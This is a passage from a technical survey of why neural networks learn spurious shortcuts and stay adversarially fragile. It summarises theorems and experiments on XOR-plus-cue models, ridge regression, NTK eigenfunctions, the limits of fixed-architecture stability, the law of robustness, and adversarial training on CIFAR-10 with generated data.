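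LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases. In the first, each unit's cue weight w₃ takes on the sign of its output weight a. The two weights start with opposite signs in some units, but training always pushes w₃ in the direction of a's sign, so w₃ soon changes sign. In their main simulation, with d = 100, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate η of 0.05, a typical reversal should take about five steps.

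Then the cue weight grows exponentially, because a larger a makes w₃ grow faster and a larger w₃ makes a grow faster. At the settings above, both grow by about 2% per step and double about every 35 steps. This phase lasts on the order of log log d/η steps, and by its end the network's answer matches the cue on almost every input. The XOR weights also grow exponentially during this phase, but they start so far behind that they remain small.

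In the last and longest phase, the cue holds back the XOR in two ways. One involves the margin, y times the network's output, which is positive for a correct answer and increases with the network's confidence. The training loss gives each example an influence of

1/(1 + e^margin)

so a margin of 3 leaves an influence of 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the start. Once the cue dominates, examples that agree with it have a margin of about γ, and counterexamples have one of about −γ. For λ = 0.01 and γ = 3, the average influence falls from 0.5 to 0.06. The counterexamples have almost full influence, but there are too few of them to make up for the rest.

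The other effect is on which inputs activate a unit. A unit with a large positive cue weight is active on nearly every input with x₃ = +1 and on hardly any with x₃ = −1, so the values of x₁ and x₂ rarely affect whether it is active. The push towards the XOR comes only from inputs where x₁ and x₂ do affect this. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that both effects weaken the push exponentially as the cue weight grows.

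### The theorem and its conditions

After on the order of log d/η steps, with high probability, the network's accuracy is

- at least 1 − d^(−C) on inputs where the cue agrees with the label
- at most d^(−C) on inputs where it disagrees

for a constant C. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0.

According to LaBonte and Muthukumar, Glasgow proved in 2024 that the same kind of network can learn the XOR from d·polylog(d) examples when there is no cue, where polylog(d) is a power of log d. The new theorem shows that the cue still dominates at that sample size, up to a small factor. The number of examples is the number of steps times the batch size. If the starting weights shrink slowly as d grows, batches of d·polylog(d) examples are large enough, but training is shorter than Glasgow's by a factor of log log d. If they shrink like a power of d, the number of steps matches Glasgow's, but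 the proof requires much larger batches. The network is then trained on far more examples than it needs to learn the XOR without the cue, and it still doesn't learn it. LaBonte and Muthukumar think the small starting weights may slow the learning of the XOR even more.

The theorem also requires λ ≪ 1/log d, so the share of counterexamples must shrink faster than 1/log d as inputs get longer. The number of counterexamples can still grow. For instance, with λ = 1/(log d)² and d(log d)⁶ examples, there are d(log d)⁴ counterexamples. In the main simulation, 1/log d is about 0.22 and λ is 0.1. Each batch of 5,000 included about 500 counterexamples, but the XOR weights stayed small.

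Only the last phase of the proof needs this condition. The cue's early exponential growth also occurs when λ stays constant. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, inputs of +1 and −1, a single cue, and batches that never repeat an example.

### When counterexamples stay common

If λ doesn't shrink, the counterexamples eventually stop the cue's growth. The cue weight grows in proportion to

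1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

which reaches zero at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), or 2.2 for λ = 0.1. At that point the counterexamples, a tenth of the data, push the cue weight down as strongly as the other nine tenths push it up. They don't oppose the XOR, which labels both groups correctly, so the XOR weights can keep growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with larger λ. The cue weights rose and then fell, and around step 500 several units began to learn the XOR. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, though some of its units still followed the cue while others followed the XOR. The share following the XOR increased with λ.

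They have no proof for this case, only a calculation for a single idealised unit. Once its cue weight has settled, its XOR weight overtakes after

log(√γ*/v) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*η) steps, with γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

where v is the size of the XOR weight at the beginning of this period. For v = 0.001, η = 0.05 and batches of 5,000, the formula gives:

| λ | Steps | Examples seen | Counterexamples seen |
|---|---|---|---|
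| 0.1 | 370 | 1.8 million | 185,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,700 | 8.4 million | 84,000 |
| 0.001 | 11,400 | 57 million | 57,000 |

Making counterexamples a hundred times rarer multiplies the training time by about 31, but the number of counterexamples seen changes much less, and it falls. At λ = 0 the XOR never overtakes the shortcut. A network of many units may need different numbers of steps, so the table is more useful for the trend than for the values. The trend may help explain why thousands of counterexamples were not enough to restore full accuracy in the experiments with coloured borders.

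### Regression: calculating the final rule

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculated where training ends instead of following the training steps. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, each made up of d numbers, and their model predicts a value from a weighted sum of all 2d numbers. The correct value is a weighted sum of the core part plus noise, so the spurious part matters only because it correlates with the core.

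A model's reliance on the spurious part is measured by replacing an input's core part with an unrelated one and calculating the covariance between the new prediction and the original value. This covariance is 0 if the model ignores the spurious part.

Ordinary least squares has an expected score of exactly 0 once there are at least 2d examples, because its estimate equals the true weights plus an error that comes only from the noise. This holds even if the spurious part is strongly correlated with the core, as long as the core doesn't completely determine it.

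A ridge penalty changes the result by adding κ times the sum of the squared weights to the error. Dividing a weight of 1 equally between two features lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5, so the penalty encourages the model to use correlated features together. For one core feature and one cue, each with variance 1, a correlation of ρ between them and unlimited data, the score is

ρ²κ / ((1 + κ)² − ρ²)

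With ρ = 0.8, it is 0 without a penalty, rises to 0.11 at κ = 0.1, and peaks at 0.20 when κ = 0.6. It then falls to 0.05 at κ = 10, because a large penalty shrinks all the weights.

The penalty also makes the cue's effect depend on its strength. At κ = 0.1, a typical change in the cue moves the prediction by 0.14. If the cue is ten times weaker, this drops to 0.007, because a faint cue needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages. If the cue is ten times stronger, the effect rises only to 0.17. A ridge penalty would therefore almost eliminate the effect of a cue as faint as the 0.0001 one in Thesing and colleagues' step-function experiment.

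Networks can behave as if they had a penalty even when nobody adds one. Bombari and Mondelli proved this for random features models, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. If such a model has far more units than training examples, its predictions nearly match those of ridge regression with a penalty of

(2d/n)·c

where n is the number of examples and c depends on how non-linear the units are. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, this penalty was about 0.05 for one common type of unit and 0.005 for an almost linear one, and only the first model relied noticeably on the spurious part. The formula predicts that reliance falls as the training set grows. It applies when n grows in proportion to d, so it is not a forecast for deep networks, although small trained networks also relied on colours and backgrounds without a penalty.

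Choosing the penalty that minimizes ordinary test error doesn't remove the reliance on the spurious part. When n is large enough relative to d, and the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best penalty falls in a range where this reliance is positive and still increases with the penalty. The spurious part helps prediction as long as the test data have the same correlations as the training data.

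### Kernel theories: calculating the speed

Two other papers use the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training. The network's error then separates into independent components, called eigenfunctions, and each shrinks exponentially at a rate given by its eigenvalue.

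*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* applies this to a linear network and data that form clusters. Suppose the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance m from zero, and the points in each cluster have variance σ² in every direction. For a cluster with a share π of the data,

- eigenvalue = σ² + πm²
- final weight = πm/(σ² + πm²), apart from its sign

Suppose the shortcut works in two clusters with 45% of the data each and fails in two with 5% each. With m = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15, so the network learns the large clusters almost four times as fast as the small ones. The imbalance persists after training, with final weights of 0.82 and 0.33. With σ² = 0.001, the final weights are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. A rare cluster therefore keeps a low weight only if its points are scattered widely enough.

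These calculations assume unlimited data, so more examples of the same kind would not remove the shortcut. This does not contradict Bombari and Mondelli's result for unpenalised regression, because their intended rule is a weighted sum, which a linear model can represent exactly. In the cluster model, the labels jump between −1 and +1, so a linear model can only approximate them, and the best approximation favours the large clusters.

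The paper also tested the link between shortcuts and large eigenvalues in trained networks. On digits with a patch in one corner, enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels aligned the shortcut label more closely with the top eigenfunctions. For a ResNet-18 trained on bird photographs and celebrity portraits, the shortcut labels aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels for those two datasets from the network's predictions on test pictures, so the true labels were unlikely to align better.

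Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a spiked covariance model, where the relevant variation in the data lies along a few directions. Here there are two, one for the core feature with strength β_c and one for the cue with strength β_s. The initial growth rates are

- core feature: β_c/2
- cue: β_s(1 − 2λ)/2

The cue therefore grows faster exactly when β_s(1 − 2λ) > β_c. At λ = 0.1, the cue must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature, and at λ = 0.4, more than five times as strong. If the cue grows faster, the loss on counterexamples increases at first while the loss on all other examples falls. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the response to the background alone settled much earlier than the response to the bird alone, as the theory predicts for a strong cue.

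The four theories make different predictions, especially about sample size:

| Theory | More examples of the same kind | Stronger correlation | Stronger cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Cue can still dominate when there are enough examples to learn the XOR alone | Cue grows faster and the XOR takes longer to overtake | Not varied |
| Bombari and Mondelli, with a penalty | Less reliance on the cue | More reliance | More reliance, up to a limit |
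| *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* | No change once data are plentiful | Faster learning and a larger final weight | Faster learning, but the final weight can fall |
| Fazla and Hashemi | No effect on early growth | Cue grows faster | Cue grows faster |

### What counts as simple

All these papers connect shortcuts with simplicity, but simplicity means something different in each. For LaBonte and Muthukumar, a simple rule depends on one coordinate instead of two. Bombari and Mondelli call a spurious feature simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions. In the cluster model, a feature is easy to learn if it comes from a large cluster. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave the strength of a feature undefined.

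Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that networks first learn the features that explain the most variance. Their formal definition of a shortcut is so broad that a classifier has one whenever a core feature exists and the classifier makes some errors. The existence of such a shortcut, like that of Thesing and colleagues' false structures, is therefore no evidence about what training tends to learn.

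Variance and the degree of the formula can give different predictions about what a network learns first. In the 32×32 line pictures with a brightness constant of 0.01, the constant has a variance of 0.10 along a single direction, while the position of the line has a variance of 0.5 along each of 62 directions. A network should therefore learn about the line first if variance sets the order, but the constant first if the degree of the formula does. Variance can also be useless for the task, since no linear rule can use the line's position to separate the classes.

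Researchers can test the claim that networks learn simple features first only if they choose a measure of simplicity before training. If they call a feature simple because the network learned it quickly, the claim is true by definition.

### Learning faster is not the same as needing fewer examples

The XOR model shows that a rule can be slow to learn by gradient training yet need few examples. Suppose a learner tries all 4,950 pairs of coordinates and keeps those whose product always matches the label or always has the opposite sign. A wrong pair survives n examples with probability 2^(1−n). With 20 examples, the chance that any wrong pair survives is below 1%, whether or not there is a cue.

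At λ = 0.1, finding the cue by a similar search takes more examples than finding the XOR. The learner has to pick the single coordinate that agrees or disagrees with the label most often, and it needs a little over 30 examples to pick the cue with 99% probability. If the cue were always right, 15 examples would be enough. The XOR is harder to find because it requires 50 times as many checks, but it needs about as many examples as the cue, or fewer.

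This difference is much larger for longer rules. If the label depended on the product of ten coordinates out of 100, a full search would need only 52 examples but would have to check about 17 trillion combinations. Gradient descent avoids such searches by following whatever lowers the error right away, and a single coordinate correlated with the label does that from the first step.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, a rule that takes more steps to learn also needs more examples, because every step uses new ones. Ordinary training reuses its examples, so more steps don't require more examples. Even in their simulation, the first batch of 5,000 had far more examples than a full search needs to identify the XOR, so the network already had enough information about the intended rule.

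If the cue and the XOR required batches of the same size, the proof's step counts would imply that the XOR needs roughly log d/log log d times as many examples as the cue. Ignoring constants, that is about 3 times as many for d = 100 and 5 times as many for d = 1,000,000. The theory thus supports Thesing and colleagues' simplicity claim insofar as training arrives at the simple rule more easily, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the simple rule needs less data.

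### When the intended feature comes first

Gradient training doesn't always learn the shortcut first. In Fazla and Hashemi's model, the core feature grows faster than the cue if β_s(1 − 2λ) < β_c. When the two are equally strong, a single counterexample in the data is enough to meet this condition. The loss then falls from the start on all examples, including the counterexamples. In a version of the model where feature strengths vary between pictures, the loss can fall early on for a counterexample with a prominent core feature while it rises for others. These results describe only the beginning of training in a network with separate parts for the two features.

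The calculation for the XOR model doesn't depend on which rule people intend. If the single coordinate were the intended concept and the XOR a shortcut, training would still push more strongly toward the single coordinate. Real tasks may include such cases, since an intended concept can be simpler than an accidental pattern. Hermann and colleagues found that AlexNet learned large letters with less training than small ones, which also shows that the feature people prefer can be the faster one to learn.

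A network that learns the shortcut first can still end up relying mainly on the intended feature. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where the colour was a shortcut that fails when the distribution changes. The networks learned the colour quickly, but the digit became dominant later. Smaller batches weakened the shortcut, while adding random noise to the pictures strengthened it, even though the noise contained no information about the label.

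Li and colleagues explain the effect of batch size by treating training examples as players in a game, each supporting either the shortcut or the core feature. In their analysis, training favours the shortcut when each step uses the whole training set and the core feature when each step uses a small random batch. They assume that the network already has separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network relied on the shortcut even though it was trained on random batches, but their proof requires batches much larger than d, which leaves little randomness in each step.

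The learning rate also matters. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* tested networks on lists of bits whose label depended on whether one group of bits had an odd number of ones. A smaller group gave the same answer in 90% of the training examples. Networks trained with large learning rates relied more on the larger, intended group and did better when the smaller group was uninformative. According to the paper, an important part of the explanation is how training responds to counterexamples to the shortcut that a network mislabels with high confidence. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the learning rate becomes small as d grows.

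The order in which a network learns features also matters for methods that try to remove shortcuts. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats its errors as likely counterexamples to the shortcut, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. This works best if the first network has learned the shortcut but not yet the intended rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that stopping the first round before the network relies mainly on the shortcut would select the wrong examples. If the network learns the intended feature first, its early errors may just be pictures that are hard to recognize.

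## When more training data does not make a classifier stable

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough extra examples turn a fragile classifier into a robust one. This works only if the learner can represent a robust classifier and its training method can find it. If either condition fails, a larger training set may not help, and in some models it makes the classifier worse.

### A fixed network and a function with endless steps

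Bastounis and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for some tasks, every ReLU network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable once there are enough samples, even though a network of a different size would be accurate and stable. Hidden units in a ReLU network output the larger of 0 and a weighted sum, as in the step-function experiment.

The tasks extend the step function of Thesing and colleagues. The label is still 1 if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd, but a now lies between ½ and 1, and x₁ can be arbitrarily close to 0. The k-th interval runs from a/(k + 1) to a/k, so there are infinitely many, and they get narrower towards 0. Each interval contains one possible sample. The second coordinate is a cue that equals a small number δ when the label is 1 and 0 otherwise.

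The theorem starts with a function from this family, a perturbation limit ε, and a distribution whose cue is small enough for that limit. It then allows any hidden-layer widths N₁, …, N_H, any failure probability p and any whole number q. Let n be the number of training and validation samples together. If

n ≥ C · max{ 1/p³, [q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…(N_H + 1)]^(3/2) }

for a fixed constant C, the following hold together with probability above 1 − p:

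- Some network with these widths labels every training and validation sample correctly.
- For every network with these widths, there is a perturbation smaller than ε that makes the network mislabel at least q of the samples. The same perturbation works for all q and changes at most two coordinates.
- A network with other dimensions labels all samples correctly, along with every point within (Cm/p)^(−4) of a sample in each coordinate, where m is the larger of the training and validation set sizes.

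The distribution depends on ε but not on the network, so the same distribution makes networks of every size fail, though larger networks can handle more samples before failing.

The first statement is easy to prove, because a network can recover the cue by computing x₂/δ. The second follows from counting the linear pieces a network can produce without the cue. If only x₁ varies, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at most once, so N₁ units divide the line into at most N₁ + 1 pieces on which the layer is linear. The next layer can divide each of these into at most N₂ + 1 pieces, and so on. On each final piece the output is linear, so it crosses the threshold between the labels at most once. If a piece covers many intervals with alternating labels, the network misclassifies about half of them.

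Intervals 2j − 1 and 2j each have a probability proportional to 1/j^(3/2), so n samples reach on the order of n^(2/3) different intervals. As n grows, the label changes eventually far outnumber the pieces, and the network can fit the data only by using the cue. The exponent 3/2 in the threshold comes from this choice of probabilities and isn't a property of neural networks.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adding training data cannot cure instability in general and can make it worse. Their theorem allows an arbitrarily large training set and a single validation sample, so a network can fail at points arbitrarily close to examples it was trained on. They also conclude that adversarial training with a fixed architecture can improve stability on these tasks only by reducing accuracy. They leave open the possibility of a cure, but it must let the network's dimensions vary with the data.

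### How far the theorem reaches

The threshold grows very quickly with the number of layers. For q = 1 and before multiplying by C, it is:

| Hidden layers | Units in each | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| 3 | 100 | 1 billion |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10^45 |

The conditions in the proof put C at about 4 million, which raises the threshold for two layers of 100 units to about 4 trillion samples. Only the term with p requires a constant that large. A constant of about 9,500 would be enough for the term with the network's size, but the threshold would still be nearly ten billion samples. No image dataset comes close to the threshold for an ordinary deep network.

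The theorem does not apply below the threshold. A stable network of the given size may exist, and training may or may not find it. Thesing and colleagues' network was large enough to represent its step function, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it learned the cue.

The theorem also guarantees a number of failures, but these may be a small share of the data. For instance, one hidden layer of 100 units can represent the first 50 intervals without the cue, using four units for each of the 25 intervals with label 1. These 50 intervals contain about 85% of the samples on average. If the network outputs 0 everywhere else, its accuracy is about 92%, and changing the cue has no effect. A network that follows the cue has 100% accuracy, which falls to 50% when the cue disappears. A fixed network can therefore avoid most of this drop by giving up perfect accuracy.

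The stable network in the third statement is also stable only in a limited sense. It ignores x₂, so changes to the cue don't affect it, but its guaranteed margin in x₁ shrinks as the training set grows. With a million training samples, the margin is 10^(−24) before C reduces it further. This follows from the task itself, because at a = 1 about a third of all samples lie in intervals narrower than 0.01, where a small change in x₁ can alter the true label.

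Bastounis and colleagues emphasise that the theorem covers uncountably many functions and distributions. These are a continuous range of settings for one construction, in which one number, a, determines the function and another determines where the sample lies within each interval. So having uncountably many of them isn't evidence that photographs behave in the same way.

The argument would apply to an image task if new pictures kept revealing more alternations between the classes, without limit, while a fragile cue still predicted the label. The striped pictures don't have this structure because there are only 60 for each brightness constant, so the stable rule doesn't become more complicated as the training set grows. For ordinary image networks, the theorem supports the narrower conclusion that perfect accuracy on training and validation data doesn't establish stability, however large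 the two sets are.

### Two networks that fit the same data

A network can also be unstable when its architecture is large enough to represent the stable rule. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs tasks on which a stable and an unstable network with the same architecture both make no errors.

For inputs with 100 coordinates, one version of the task works as follows. Half the samples belong to class 1 and are corners of a cube, with every coordinate equal to +0.1 or −0.1. The other half belong to class 0, and each has at least one coordinate beyond ±0.11. All samples have Euclidean length 1. The two networks use different cut-offs:

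- unstable: answer 1 if every coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1
- stable: answer 1 if every coordinate lies between −0.105 and 0.105

Both networks label every possible sample correctly, but the unstable network's boundary passes through the samples of class 1. Moving any coordinate of a corner outwards, even slightly, changes its label. A random perturbation leaves the label unchanged only if it moves all 100 coordinates inwards, which has a probability of 2^(−100). Random noise therefore almost always flips the label, whereas it mostly cancelled out in the linear classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues studied. The stable network's labels don't change under any perturbation shorter than 0.005.

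The instability affects nearly half the data because nearly half the samples are corners. A set of 10,000 samples has a more than 99.9% chance of containing at least 4,800 corners.

The two networks have identical weights and differ only in their biases, the constants added to each unit's weighted sum. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues show that the difference can be arbitrarily small, but this is partly an effect of scale. The last unit checks only whether its input is below 0, so multiplying all first-layer weights and biases by the same positive number changes no answers. A tiny multiplier makes the absolute difference between the biases tiny, but they still differ by 5%.

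More samples from this distribution can't help choose between the networks, because neither ever makes an error. Penalising large weights doesn't help either, since the weights are the same.

The construction relies on a loss that is zero whenever the final label is right. Most image classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which also rewards confidence. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out that this training keeps increasing the margins after the network labels every example correctly. This would tend to move the boundary away from the corners. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy, but warn that checking all perturbations around every sample can take too much computation when there are many coordinates.

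They also show that a network can be stable around every sample in its training and validation sets but unstable around a future one. To construct such a case, they move a few corners outwards until they lie exactly on the stable network's boundary. If a new sample is one of these with probability u, all of them are missing from a set of M samples with probability

(1 − u)^M

With M = 60,000, this probability falls below 5% once u exceeds about 1 in 20,000. A thorough check on a large dataset is therefore likely to miss only rare failures, which matter mainly where a single failure has serious consequences.

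The 2021 and 2023 results are compatible because they concern different obstacles to stability. In the 2021 tasks, the data eventually exceed what a fixed architecture can represent without the cue, so stability may require a larger network. In the 2023 tasks, the architecture can represent the stable rule, but minimizing the loss does not favor it, so a larger network isn't enough.

### Noisy labels and the size of the model

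Noise in the labels can also make stability depend on the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) describes this for functions that predict a number. A function is L-Lipschitz if changing the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r, so a small L means a smooth function. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each with d coordinates, more closely than the noise should allow. Under the law's assumptions about the data, L must then be at least of the order of

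√(nd/p)

With about as many parameters as examples, L grows like √d. Keeping L constant takes on the order of nd parameters.

A smooth function of many coordinates has nearly the same value at almost every input, so it rarely matches random noise at n different points. Adding parameters gives more candidate functions, which raises the chance that one of them matches.

A classifier jumps from one label to another, so L is infinite for every classifier that uses more than one label. von Berg and colleagues therefore replace smoothness with class stability, S, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They prove that, with high probability, every classifier that fits the noise has

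S < max{ (3K/η)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·log(6K/η)) }

where K is a constant and η is the amount by which the classifier overfits. Three conditions matter most:

- Even the best classifier in the family has an error of at least η on new data, for example because some labels are wrong.
- The training error is at least η below that best possible error.
- Every L-Lipschitz function of the inputs differs from its average by t or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

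The third condition, isoperimetry, holds with a constant c for points spread evenly over a sphere, among other distributions. In the basic version of the result, the family is finite and p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in it, which roughly corresponds to the number of parameters; p must be at least n. Von Berg and colleagues also prove a version for infinite families, using a measure based on how far the network's scores are from a tie.

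When d is large and p is close to n, both terms in the bound are small, so the classifier must be unstable. The first term stays constant only if p grows in proportion to nd, which is about 47 million for the full MNIST training set and 154 million for the full CIFAR-10 training set. Images may vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, and von Berg and colleagues note that d can then be the number of directions. With 20 directions, nd would be about 1.2 million for MNIST and 1 million for CIFAR-10.

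The bound also shows when more data can make a network less stable. If p stays the same and the network keeps fitting the noise, quadrupling the number of examples halves the first term. But if the network no longer fits the noise, the bound doesn't apply, and the network may be stable at its existing size. The bound also doesn't apply to the striped pictures or the step function, because their labels contain no noise and a perfect classifier exists.

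Meeting the size requirement doesn't guarantee stability. According to von Berg and colleagues, Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that having enough parameters guarantees smoothness in one kind of very wide network, but not in random features models. The law also concerns only small perturbations. Theoretical work on whether larger models cope better with a change of distribution has produced mixed results.

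### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until it labelled at least 99% of its training pictures correctly, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

The estimate of class stability came from running several attacks on each test picture. The value recorded for each picture was the Euclidean length of the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, or 2.0 if no attack succeeded within that length. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of pictures.

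On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar pattern. The eight-layer networks that reached 99% training accuracy had between about 1.2 million and 36 million weights, well below the 154 million that nd gives when d counts every colour value. The bound sets only an upper limit, up to an unknown constant, so a rise in stability is consistent with it but doesn't confirm that nd weights are required.

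Training time can affect such a comparison, as the results on MNIST show. With eight layers, stability at first fell as the networks became wider. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes over the data to reach 99%, while the widest needed only two, and longer training increases the margins. When von Berg and colleagues gave every network seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

Another exception appeared in artificial Gaussian data. When the data had low variance, stability rose with network width and then leveled off. At higher variance, stability eventually fell as the networks got wider. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to a larger isoperimetric constant c, but say that confirming the explanation would require testing more widths and more complex datasets.

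Class stability measures the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, whether or not the label is correct, so it differs from robust accuracy. The fully connected networks labelled only about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so the average includes many stable wrong answers. It can also hide a group of pictures very close to the boundary. These experiments vary the size of the network and not the number of training pictures, so they don't directly test the effect of adding data.

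### Enough data, but too much computation

Sometimes the data are enough to identify a robust classifier, but finding it takes too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) showed that for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier if one exists and computing time is unlimited.

A finite family illustrates why. Suppose one of N classifiers makes no errors under any allowed perturbation. A learner can test every classifier on perturbed training examples and keep one that never fails. A classifier with a robust error above α survives n examples with a probability of at most e^(−αn), so

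n = log(N/δ)/α

examples are enough to rule out all such classifiers with probability 1 − δ. For N = 2^1000 and α = δ = 1%, that is about 70,000 examples, slightly more than MNIST's training set. But the search may have to test 2^1000 classifiers, which no computer could do.

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which an efficient method can find a simple linear rule that classifies the data accurately, but the rule is fragile. A classifier that withstands much larger perturbations exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. However, no efficient method in the statistical query model, which covers a large class of learning methods, can find a classifier that is robust even to small perturbations.

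In the statistical query model, a learner gets approximate averages over the distribution instead of individual examples. Gradient descent on large batches fits this description well, because each step depends on an average over many examples. On the constructed task, these averages contain almost no information about the robust rule, so a learner needs exponentially many queries to find it. More examples make each average more accurate but don't reduce the number of queries needed.

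This problem was milder in the XOR model, where a modest search over pairs of coordinates was enough. The result of Bubeck and colleagues is stronger because it covers every method in the query model, but it depends on a specially constructed distribution. It doesn't show that robust image classification is equally hard, or rule out methods that use individual examples in other ways.

### When more data lowers ordinary accuracy

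Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found cases where adversarially trained models perform worse on unperturbed test data when they are trained on more data. These results concern the models' standard performance, not their robust accuracy.

They studied two Gaussian classes with opposite templates, as Schmidt and colleagues did, but with a loss that changes linearly with the classifier's score. The effect of more data depended on the size of the perturbations used in training:

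- With weak perturbations, more data improved performance.
- With medium ones, the test loss fell, then rose, then fell again.
- With strong ones, the test loss began to rise almost immediately.

The case of strong perturbations is easy to reproduce for a single pixel. Suppose the template value is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and training chooses a weight between −1 and 1 that maximises the average score under the worst perturbation of size ε. If the pixel's average value, after multiplying each example by its label, is above ε, the best weight is 1. If it is below −ε, the best weight is −1, and otherwise the best weight is 0. Averaged over random training sets, the weight is:

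| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

For unperturbed pictures, the correct weight on the pixel is positive. At ε = 0.5, more examples bring the weight closer to 1. At ε = 1.5, a perturbation can outweigh the template, so the pixel is useless under attack. With few examples, noise sometimes makes the pixel look reliable, and the classifier uses it, which helps on unperturbed pictures. With more examples, the pixel no longer looks reliable, so training discards it.

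In this calculation, the extra data have exactly the effect they should have in adversarial training. If every pixel has the same template value, perturbations of 1.5 can exchange the two classes, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%. Standard accuracy falls because the training goal is unattainable.

Min and colleagues also analysed a two-dimensional task using the ordinary error rate instead of the linear loss. They proved that when perturbations are large, more data always makes the adversarially trained classifier worse on unperturbed inputs. Both results depend on perturbations that are large relative to the difference between the classes, so they don't imply that more data hurts when ε is small.

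## Robustness and shortcut use as real image datasets grow

Depending on the task, extra training data can make a classifier more robust, leave it as fragile as before or lower its accuracy. For real photographs, the longest record of these effects comes from CIFAR-10. Robustness tests on this dataset usually set ε at 8/255, so each colour value can change by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts a picture as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four. As with projected gradient descent, the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure.

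### Millions of generated pictures

In 2018, the best network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 original pictures had a robust accuracy of 47%, measured with a weaker attack than the later results. The dataset has no more training pictures, so researchers began to generate them. Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, reached about 66% by adding generated pictures to adversarial training. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 70.7% with a better generator and up to 50 million pictures.

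These generators were trained on the same 50,000 original images, so a method that trains on their output still uses only 50,000 examples from the real distribution. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, each unlabelled picture was a fresh draw. Larger networks and better training recipes also contributed to the rise from 47% to 70.7%, but the rise suggests that the originals contained much more information about a robust classifier than earlier training had extracted.

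Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, came close to isolating the effect of the generated pictures. They adversarially trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) each time and varied only the share of generated pictures in the training data. The generated pictures came from a pool of 50 million. For this comparison they used projected gradient descent with 40 steps, which is cheaper than AutoAttack:

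| Share of generated pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.9 | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 94.4% | 73.6% |

A 10% share produced about two thirds of the total gain in standard accuracy but only a third of the gain in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy kept improving with more pictures for longer, as in the 2018 experiments on random subsets. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because a larger share of generated pictures also means fewer repeats of the originals. Networks can lose robustness when adversarial training repeats the same pictures too often, and Wu and colleagues tested each network at the end of training, after any such loss would have occurred.

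The table also shows that robust accuracy takes much more data than standard accuracy. Trained on the originals alone, the transformer labelled 77.2% of unperturbed pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy was still below 77.2% with a pool a thousand times as large. Ordinary training on the originals gives a higher standard accuracy, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists as 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network. A standard accuracy of 74% therefore takes fewer than 50,000 pictures, while the networks that reached a robust accuracy of 74% trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated ones.

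### A scaling law for robust accuracy

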